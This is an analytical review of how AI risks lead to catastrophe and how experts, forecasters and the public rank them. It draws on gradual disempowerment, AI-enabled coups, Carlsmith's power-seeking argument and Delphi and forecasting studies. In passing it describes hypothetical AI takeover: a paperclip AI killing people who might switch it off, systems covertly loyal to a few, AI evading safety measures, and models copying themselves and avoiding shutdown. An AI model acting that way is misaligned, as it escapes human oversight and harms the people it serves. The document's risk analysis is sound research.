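| Conflict between states | No | Varies | Feedback loops | Second |

Some of these answers are debatable. Chin calls the effects of gradual loss of control "variable" in the detailed discussion but first-order in the summary. Chin also says that the harm from CBRN weapons stays mostly with those involved, but a pandemic would spread beyond them. The most useful distinction for estimating risk is between linear steps and feedback loops. An analyst can multiply the probabilities of linear steps, but in a loop the later steps change the earlier ones, so multiplying may give a badly wrong estimate.

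Chin's example of a direct pathway is an engineered pathogen. A developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and someone who wants to do harm uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent. Developers can try to interrupt this pathway early by limiting what the tool can do, and health authorities can try to interrupt it later by preparing for outbreaks.

The gradual pathway begins with AI that can do many kinds of work. Employers adopt it widely, people lose the jobs they depend on, and eventually they can't afford basic necessities and lose control over their lives. This happens without any attack or malfunction. The first step is hard to prevent because most people want capable AI, so Chin expects governments to act mainly at later steps, by managing how society adopts AI and by providing for people's needs.

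Chin gives a historical precedent for each pathway, and neither was a catastrophe. In the American anthrax attacks of 2001, a person with expert knowledge and sophisticated laboratory equipment killed five people and infected 17 others. The attacks show that someone may want to use a biological weapon, but five deaths is a tenth of even California's threshold. For the gradual pathway, Chin chose the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped almost $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. Traders had adopted those algorithms over years. Prices recovered within half an hour, so the crash is better evidence that automated systems can fail suddenly than that such failures do lasting damage.

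### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction among existential catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is one sudden event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI takes over the world's resources to make more of them, and kills people because they might switch it off.

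In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this from a decisive catastrophe, which has a single source, affects every part of society, and accelerates at once. The disruptions in an accumulative catastrophe come from many AI systems, reach some parts of society before others, and build up slowly as they interact.

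Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any official source refuse to cooperate with attempts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

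A cyberattack that blacked out three continents would by itself be a catastrophe under most of the thresholds in use. The probability of an existential catastrophe depends on the chance of an initial disaster and the chance that people then can't recover from it. In Kasirzadeh's story, distrust and inequality mainly raise the second. A fair test of each social problem's role would be to remove it and ask whether society would still collapse. Distrust clearly matters in the story, since it stops people from cooperating after the blackouts. Discrimination appears beforehand, as profiling that treats some groups unjustly, but Kasirzadeh doesn't describe any effect it has once the power fails. Kasirzadeh also notes that not every social risk has existential implications.

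One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, and the same connections carried vaccines and aid. Kasirzadeh's reply therefore makes a worldwide disaster more plausible but doesn't show that it would be permanent.

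A second objection is that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as realistic and proposes that researchers monitor warning signs and build computer simulations of how the disruptions interact. Until they have such simulations, the accumulative view gives a reason to study links between social problems, but it doesn't show how strong those links are.

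### Job loss and the concentration of power

Chin's gradual pathway leaves out an important step. If AI did most of the work, a country would probably be very rich, and voters could tax its companies to support everyone who had lost a job. For the pathway to lead to catastrophe, something would have to stop voters from doing this.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary people have influence even where their formal rights are weak, because they can strike, resign, refuse orders or shop elsewhere. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI can fill all those roles, states and companies can prosper without most people and have less reason to serve them. Formal rights may then weaken too. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for rules that suit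 them, and AI systems may increasingly shape the culture and news voters rely on.

This could happen if each company and state just kept choosing the cheaper or more effective option, without any AI system rebelling or any person planning it. If people permanently lost the ability to influence their own future, that would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. If AI replaced a tenth of workers, the rest would still have most of their bargaining power, and the government would still depend on their taxes. "Job loss" therefore covers two different problems. Ordinary unemployment, even if severe, has no obvious route to permanent disempowerment. Replacing almost everyone could lead to it, though it is uncertain whether AI will go that far and whether voters would act before they lost their influence.

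Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. Several are autocracies, but Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, is a wealthy democracy. This suggests people can keep control of a government that doesn't need their labour, at least if they had firm control of it beforehand. Competition may make this harder with AI, since a country that slowed adoption to protect its workers could fall behind one that didn't.

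Power can also become concentrated much faster, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country by force has always required the help of many people, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI could remove that obstacle in several ways. A head of state might replace soldiers with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone who helps build military or government systems might secretly make them loyal to a small group. Or a few people at a company or in a government might have sole access to AI far stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

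This chain is shorter than the one through job loss. A small group needs control over very capable AI, the AI has to be able to replace the people who would otherwise resist, and the group has to attempt a coup. The least certain step is probably the one from a coup to a lasting catastrophe. Chin describes the 1973 coup in Chile, after which a military dictatorship ruled for 17 years, tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. This was a terrible harm, but the dictatorship killed far fewer than a million people, and it ended. A coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers stayed in power permanently and extended their control across the world. AI surveillance could help them stay in power, which makes Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's arrow from surveillance to tyranny more important than it looks on its own.

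Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups both depend on AI making people's cooperation unnecessary. Paying an income to people who lost their jobs would prevent poverty, but it wouldn't restore their bargaining power. Requiring that people remain in key military and government posts would do more to prevent both, even if it saved hardly any jobs.

### Telling strong links from weak ones

Some invented numbers show how to compare an indirect pathway with a direct one. Suppose AI-related job loss raises the chance of a breakdown in cooperation between states from 10% to 12%. If cooperation breaks down, the chance of a catastrophe is 3%, and if it doesn't, 1%. Job loss then contributes:

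(12% − 10%) × (3% − 1%) = 0.04 percentage points

The total chance of catastrophe rises from 1.20% to 1.24%. Now suppose that AI also adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a certain kind of attack, and that half of such attacks are catastrophic:

0.2 points × 50% = 0.1 percentage points

The direct pathway contributes two and a half times as much as job loss, even though job loss has ten times as large an effect on its first step. Job loss contributes less because a breakdown in cooperation usually doesn't lead to a catastrophe, and because some catastrophes would happen without one.

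The number of steps matters for the same reason. The two-point rise in the chance of a breakdown might involve two steps. Job loss could make it 10 points more likely that hostile nationalists win an election, and their victory could make a breakdown 20 points more likely. Multiplying 10% by 20% gives the two points, so two fairly large effects combine into a small one, and each further step would shrink it again. A long chain is strong only if nearly every step has a very large effect.

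These estimates are also uncertain. Each is the product of two numbers, and if each number could be half or double its stated value, job loss contributes between 0.01 and 0.16 points and the attack between 0.025 and 0.4. These ranges overlap so much that the two problems might well belong in the same tier. A social problem may also have several pathways to catastrophe. If job loss had three, each contributing 0.04 points, its total would be about 0.12 and it would rank above the attack. Analysts who trace only the best-known pathway for each problem will tend to underrate problems that contribute through many small ones.

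#### What AI adds

The 0.2 points in the example are a marginal risk because they exclude attacks that would have happened anyway. If the chance of an attack is 1% without AI and 1.2% with it, an analyst who counts all of the 1.2% would put the contribution at 0.6 points, six times too high.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for avoiding this mistake in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which concerns models that anyone can download. An analyst first describes the threat, and then finds out how large it is without these models and how well existing defences work. Only then does the analyst look for evidence that the models add something, ask how easily people could defend against the addition, and state the remaining assumptions. (OpenAI applies a similar idea in its "net new" criterion for choosing which risks to track.)

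Marginal risk depends on what the analyst removes for the comparison. If ten companies offer equally capable models, withdrawing one may not hinder an attacker at all, so each model has a marginal risk near zero, but withdrawing all ten might hinder the attacker a great deal. A company deciding whether to release a model has some reason to consider the effect of removing that model alone, but a ranking of social problems needs to consider the effect of removing all ten.

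Marginal risk is especially easy to forget with false information, because people refused vaccines and believed conspiracy theories long before anyone could generate text automatically. AI could make a pandemic deadlier in this way only through people who believe a falsehood because of AI and then behave differently.

#### How long the effect lasts and whether anyone can remove it

A harm that people can quickly reverse has less time to combine with other dangers. Suppose the figures in the example are yearly, job loss damages cooperation for ten years, and developers find a way to block the attack after two. Job loss then contributes about 0.4 points in total and the attack about 0.2, which reverses their order. A tyranny that could last for centuries might therefore deserve a high rank even if its yearly probability is very low.

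It also matters whether solving the social problem would lower the extreme risk. AI-generated falsehoods may make a pandemic deadlier, but if people would find equally harmful falsehoods elsewhere, removing the AI-generated ones would save few lives. Conversely, screening orders for dangerous biological materials could lower the risk from AI-assisted weapons without making any AI model safer.

*A Critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote for a contest in finding flaws in influential texts, objects that Ord's ranking put a great deal of effort into the probability of each risk and hardly any into how easily people could reduce it. It argues that biological risks may be easier to reduce than uncontrolled AI, because scientists understand them fairly well and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation.

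Discrimination matters in its own right, but it does poorly on most of these tests. In the most plausible path to catastrophe, unfair decisions by AI systems make people distrust institutions, and that distrust weakens the response to a crisis. But institutions lose trust for many other reasons, AI's share of unfair decisions is uncertain, and no one has shown that fairer software would noticeably improve a country's response to a pandemic or war.

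### Putting numbers on whole pathways

Several researchers have used numbers like these in earnest. An influential early attempt was *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that first appeared in 2021. Carlsmith broke the danger from uncontrolled AI by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

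1. People will be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a price they can afford (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look worth using (40%).
4. Some of these systems will seek power and do very great damage (65%).
5. The problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
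6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced so much since then that the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but many later estimates use the same method.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from four ways humanity could avoid destruction. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI does emerge, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. In this model, humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each calculated on the assumption that the previous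 safeguards have failed.

The table shows the results for five imaginary people.

| View | Scientific barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in safe goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
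| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist gives each safeguard one-ninth of the optimist's chance of working and ends up with a chance of destruction 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that reasonable disagreements about each safeguard can produce an enormous disagreement about the overall risk. They also think the strong optimist is overconfident. If there is an 80% chance that barriers or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI, the other two safeguards together need more than a 75% chance of working when those fail to keep the risk below 5%.

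The table is useful for working out what a person's views imply, but none of its inputs are measurements. The results also depend on definitions. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they count a drastic, lasting fall in population or the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction, so their figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's, which end in 2070. The paper also contains an arithmetic error. For someone who gives each safeguard a chance between 5% and 25%, it reports a risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or 32%.

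SaferAI, a French nonprofit, brought this approach closer to ordinary risk assessment at the end of 2025 with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its researchers divided each type of attack into stages and estimated how AI changes four quantities:

expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

If AI raised each of the four quantities by half, expected harm would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5). SaferAI took its estimates from a Delphi study of human experts and from language models playing experts, and linked them to AI systems' scores on hacking tests. It then sampled repeatedly from the estimated ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

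These models let researchers replace a guess with a measurement when one becomes available. They work best for short, direct pathways. Building one for gradual disempowerment would be much harder, because nobody can count the attackers or observe repeated attempts. Expected harm also doesn't show how much of the total comes from rare, extreme outcomes.

People may repeat a published estimate without checking how it was made. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) reviews estimates of existential risks and finds that researchers often cite figures from poorly applied methods even when better ones exist.

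### Chains that seem too weak or too convincing

An analyst can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a total of 11%, and twenty give about 1%. But describing an event in more detail doesn't make it less likely. If an analyst splits one 80% step into two equally likely ones, each should get about 89%, not 80%, because 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.8. Analysts can also underestimate the total by forgetting that the early steps make the later ones more likely. If people have already built a dangerous AI system and lost control of it, the people in charge were probably careless, so further failures are more likely.

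A chain also leaves out other pathways to the same outcome. If one of Carlsmith's premises turned out to be false, AI could still cause a catastrophe through terrorism or a coup. Multiplying the probabilities in a chain therefore gives the probability of only one pathway, and the probability that the problem leads to catastrophe by any pathway should be higher.

Detail can also mislead in the other direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The first can't be more likely, since it is one example of the second, but it makes a better story. Kasirzadeh's account of 2040 is similarly detailed, and could easily leave a reader more worried than the argument justifies. Estimating the probability of the collapse before adding the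 blackouts and riots gives some protection against this.

People can also choose the framework that supports what they already believe. *A Critique of The Precipice* imagines two people arguing over whether AI or nuclear war should take priority. One points out that an AI catastrophe is more likely and may come without warning. The other replies that nuclear war could come sooner, and that even a limited one would leave humanity more exposed to other dangers. The paper criticizes Ord for giving no rule for combining these considerations. Ord's formula can settle part of the argument, since both people can express nuclear war's effect on other dangers as a change in probability. They would still have to agree on how much extra weight to give a danger because it could come sooner.

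One objection is that some chain of events could connect any social problem to catastrophe. The tests above answer this in most cases, because a chain of many small effects has almost no effect on the risk. They help less when nobody knows whether a link raises or lowers the risk. For example, mass unemployment might set states against each other, but it might also turn voters against AI and slow the development of systems that nobody can control.

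Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, the public sees no reason to stop AI development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since any one accident would do great harm and may do little to bring about a ban. But the example shows that even a serious AI accident could either raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe.

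## What experts judge most dangerous

Causal analysis often reaches a step whose probability nobody can measure, so researchers usually ask experts to estimate it. The most direct attempt to have experts compare AI problems with one another is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026.

The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and other organisations. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after seeing charts of everyone's answers. In total, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

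For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 10 points on "catastrophic" was giving a 10% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

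Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions.

### The order of the risks

The first five rows of the table show the risks with the highest average severity. The others are included because they stayed above 10% with mitigations or are among the seven problems. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

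| Risk | Experts | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
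| Environmental harm | 34 | Lower | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | Lower | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Lower | Above 11% | 11% |
| Disinformation and influence | 96 | Lower | Above 5% | 5–10% |
| Discrimination | 100 | Lower | Above 5% | 5–10% |

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from the trade publication PPC Land. The ranges for discrimination and disinformation follow from the findings that, even with mitigations, every risk had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe and only five stayed above 10%.

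"AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest match to loss of human control. "False information" covers falsehoods AI systems produce by accident, while "disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns and surveillance. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or countries to build AI. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

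Ranking risks by average severity gives a different top five from ranking them by their chance of catastrophe. Average severity treats the levels as evenly spaced, although "substantial" harm stops at 99 deaths and "severe" harm at a million. A risk with an even chance of being minor (2) or catastrophic (5) scores 3.5, the same as a risk with an even chance of being substantial (3) or severe (4), even though only the first could be a catastrophe. False information is in the top five for severity, but environmental harm and AI pursuing its own goals both have a higher chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the right column to use for a ranking by extreme risk.

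Even in that column, the exact order means little. The half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The gap of almost nine points between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably too large to be due to chance, though their intervals overlap slightly.

The experts' estimates also span a narrow range. Under business as usual, the highest chance of catastrophe is less than five times the lowest, and with mitigations it is less than two and a half times the lowest. 80,000 Hours looks for differences of about a factor of 100, so by its standards all 24 risks would be nearly tied. The risks may differ more than these figures suggest, because the way the experts gave their answers may have pushed the figures together.

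#### What mitigations change

Pragmatic mitigations cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from dangerous capabilities and weapons by a little over 40%. The chance from environmental harm fell by only about 30%, from 17% to 12%, so it tied for first place with risks that had started well above it. One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it.

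Mitigations lowered the risk from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons the most, by nine or ten percentage points each, compared with five for environmental harm. A government that wants to prevent as many catastrophes as possible should compare percentage-point reductions rather than proportional ones.

These figures are only weak evidence of how solvable each problem is. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The researchers didn't ask what the policies would cost or which ones would work. They also point out that the highest estimates had the most room to fall.

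### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to the environment, unequal treatment and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that ran the study, told experts to rate each risk by the highest level that any of the ten reached. A risk could therefore be rated catastrophic because it cost $100 billion, even if nobody died.

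Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" but doesn't mention financial losses in that sentence. Some of the experts behind the 21% estimate may have been thinking of an extremely expensive cyberattack.

The financial threshold matters most for job loss. PPC Land quotes an expert who objected that "substantial" harm, which starts at $1 million, had already happened, giving the example of 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year being out of work for a year. If two million people, a little over 1% of the American workforce, lost that salary for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total. Ordinary unemployment could therefore count as a catastrophe in this study, even though there is no obvious way it would lead to mass death or permanent disempowerment.

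Discrimination could reach the threshold in the same way. One expert thought that pragmatic mitigations would struggle to keep its cost under $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over the five years. Another put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe", leaving nothing for catastrophe. They may have disagreed about how harmful discrimination will be, or one may have been adding up five years of harm while the other pictured a single event. The question asked how likely each level of harm was to occur over the next five years, which allows either reading. (Discrimination could also qualify without any financial loss, if it amounted to "systemic oppression at global scale".)

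Experts were also unsure whether to rate all the harm or only the marginal risk. One gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant, and this may cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive test that their insurance wouldn't cover, the same patients might do no better without the formula. An expert who counted every death would rate the risk much higher than one who subtracted the deaths that would happen anyway.

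#### Environmental harm

The result for environmental harm is surprising because the scale's threshold for environmental catastrophe is "continental-scale devastation", and it is hard to see how AI could cause that by 2030. Chin reported that the 200 leading digital companies cause less than 1% of energy-related emissions. It is much easier to imagine AI causing $100 billion in damage.

Experts gave one set of points for all ten kinds of harm together, so the ratings don't show whether the result depends on the financial threshold. The comment that Saeri and colleagues chose to illustrate the result mentions energy use and pressure on resources, but not cost.

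The small number of raters is another possible explanation. If four of the 34 experts each put 50 points on catastrophe instead of none, the average would rise by about six percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two scenarios.

#### Adding the risks together

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If all 18 could only happen together, the chance would be 10%.

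Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The risks also overlap, so adding up the percentages could count the same deaths more than once. If companies rushed out a model with weak safeguards and a terrorist used it to start a pandemic, an expert could reasonably count the deaths under dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

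The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that most established rules for managing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is a reason to do more about all 18 risks, but it doesn't help rank them.

### What the same experts worry about

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that most concerned them as causes of harm by 2030. The most common choices were:

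- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a basic view of the facts (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

If each expert had picked three risks at random, 12.5% of them would have picked any given risk, on average. About twice that share picked the most frequently chosen risk, so nearly three-quarters left it out.

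The concern ranking differs from the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency, came eighth in concern but 20th in severity. Deliberate disinformation came third in concern but was outside the top five for severity, while accidental false information was in the top five for severity but not for concern.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks that were prominent outside their own field, or harms that the severity scale didn't capture well. The question's wording may also matter, because it covered harm of any size. Someone who expects overreliance to do moderate harm to hundreds of millions of people could sensibly make it a top concern while giving it almost no chance of killing a million.

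The question about concerns has the advantage that the same people compared all 24 risks, whereas in the severity ranking a different group rated each one. Weapons and power centralisation came near the top on both measures, so their high positions are less likely to be an accident of who rated them. Environmental harm was not among the top five concerns, so its position in the severity ranking lacks this support.

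### Forecasting tournaments

People who know a subject well may still predict it poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has therefore compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on many topics.

The best-known study of expert opinion on these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the danger from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute took them through four stages and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

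A catastrophe in this tournament meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives these median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
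| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to kill everyone. A ranking of AI problems could also change with the severity of the harm being considered. For example, cyberattacks might rank first for losses of $100 billion, while loss of control might rank first for extinction.

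Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournament participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in their own Delphi study. The studies' different thresholds for a catastrophe might explain the entire gap. If deaths followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.05, only about one in 1,100 disasters that killed a million people would kill 800 million. Scaling 21.5% by that ratio gives about 0.02%, which is within the tournament's range. But nobody knows the real exponent for AI, and many Delphi experts may have been thinking of financial losses rather than deaths.

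#### Who has been more accurate

The disagreement within the tournament is harder to explain away, since both groups used the same definitions. Karger and colleagues found that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the institute had hoped to learn whether forecasters who are more accurate in the short term give higher or lower estimates of long-term danger. This result gives no reason to trust one group's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

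Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would advance. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July of that year. In a ranking of AI problems by how soon they could become catastrophic, the same error would make those that depend on highly capable AI look too distant.

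#### Why sceptics and the concerned disagree

In a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, about 170 times less. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

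The researchers found few questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models can gain resources, copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Neither group changed its views much during the study.

The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether a catastrophe would come this century. Such a sceptic would have good reason to rank sudden loss of control low for now, but much less reason to dismiss slow changes such as gradual disempowerment.

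#### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025. The institute reports that experts in the early rounds expected AI to affect society greatly by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast and how much.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports panellists' estimates of when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert estimate was 2050 and the median superforecaster estimate was 2047. The panel didn't rank AI problems, but its timelines affect the order in which they are ranked.

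If they are right, AI won't replace nearly all human work until long after 2030, so the main pathway from job loss to permanent disempowerment falls outside the Delphi study's five-year period. A Delphi expert could give that pathway no points and still think it the greatest danger of the century. If the panel is underestimating AI again, the pathway could matter much sooner.

The panel also shows how easily a survey's wording can distort its result. One question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each outcome, then corrected this after outside criticism. Someone certain that 60% of the panel would choose "moderate" would answer 60%, but would put the probability of "moderate" winning at 100%.

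### Economists and the public

Economists may be better judges of job loss and inequality than specialists in AI risk. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists and other groups about growth and employment. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore leave much of the dispute over job loss unresolved.

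In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists raised extreme outcomes themselves, existential risk in particular, when they considered very rapid progress. Others doubted that a rich country could keep growing by more than 10% a year, because none ever has, and pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build. An economist who expects such delays also has reason to expect slower job losses and more time for governments to respond.

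The University of Chicago's Clark Center, which regularly polls economists, raised a different danger in September 2026, the AI investment boom. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes the concern that investors have overvalued AI companies and that so much spending in one industry puts the whole economy at risk. The largest data-centre companies look set to invest about $800 billion this year. A loss of one-eighth of that would reach the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold, but none of the study's 24 risks explicitly covers an investment crash, so its experts did not rank it separately.

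The economists' poll and the Delphi study can't be combined into one ranking. Economies could recover from a crash that cost far more than $100 billion, so economists could be very worried about a crash without thinking it threatened many lives.

#### How the public ranks AI problems

The Pew Research Center put the same list of harms to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, and published the results the next year in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. For three harms that correspond to the seven problems, these are the shares who were extremely or very concerned:

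| Harm | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| People losing their jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions that AI makes | 55% | 55% |

Pew found that the public was almost equally concerned about job loss and bias, while experts were more than twice as likely to be highly concerned about bias as about job loss. In the Delphi study, with mitigations in place, the estimated chance of catastrophe was higher for unemployment than for discrimination. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Pew asked about concern, not the worst possible outcome. People can reasonably worry more about a common and unjust harm than about one with a greater chance of extreme outcomes.

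More recent polls show that many people also fear the most extreme outcome. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026), apparently about the same poll, gives the figure as 63%. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

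Such polls measure how worried people are about one outcome. Someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction might still want the government to deal with job loss first, and a poll can't show this unless it asks them to choose. The headline describes people as terrified, which is a stronger claim than that they see a moderate risk.

### How expert judgement can go wrong

People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it. Saeri and colleagues could track the response to 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) took part. If those 163 gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe on average and the other 663 would have said 5%, the average for all 826 would be about 8%. The researchers also accepted people who nominated themselves, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

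People who don't specialise in AI risk also worry about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

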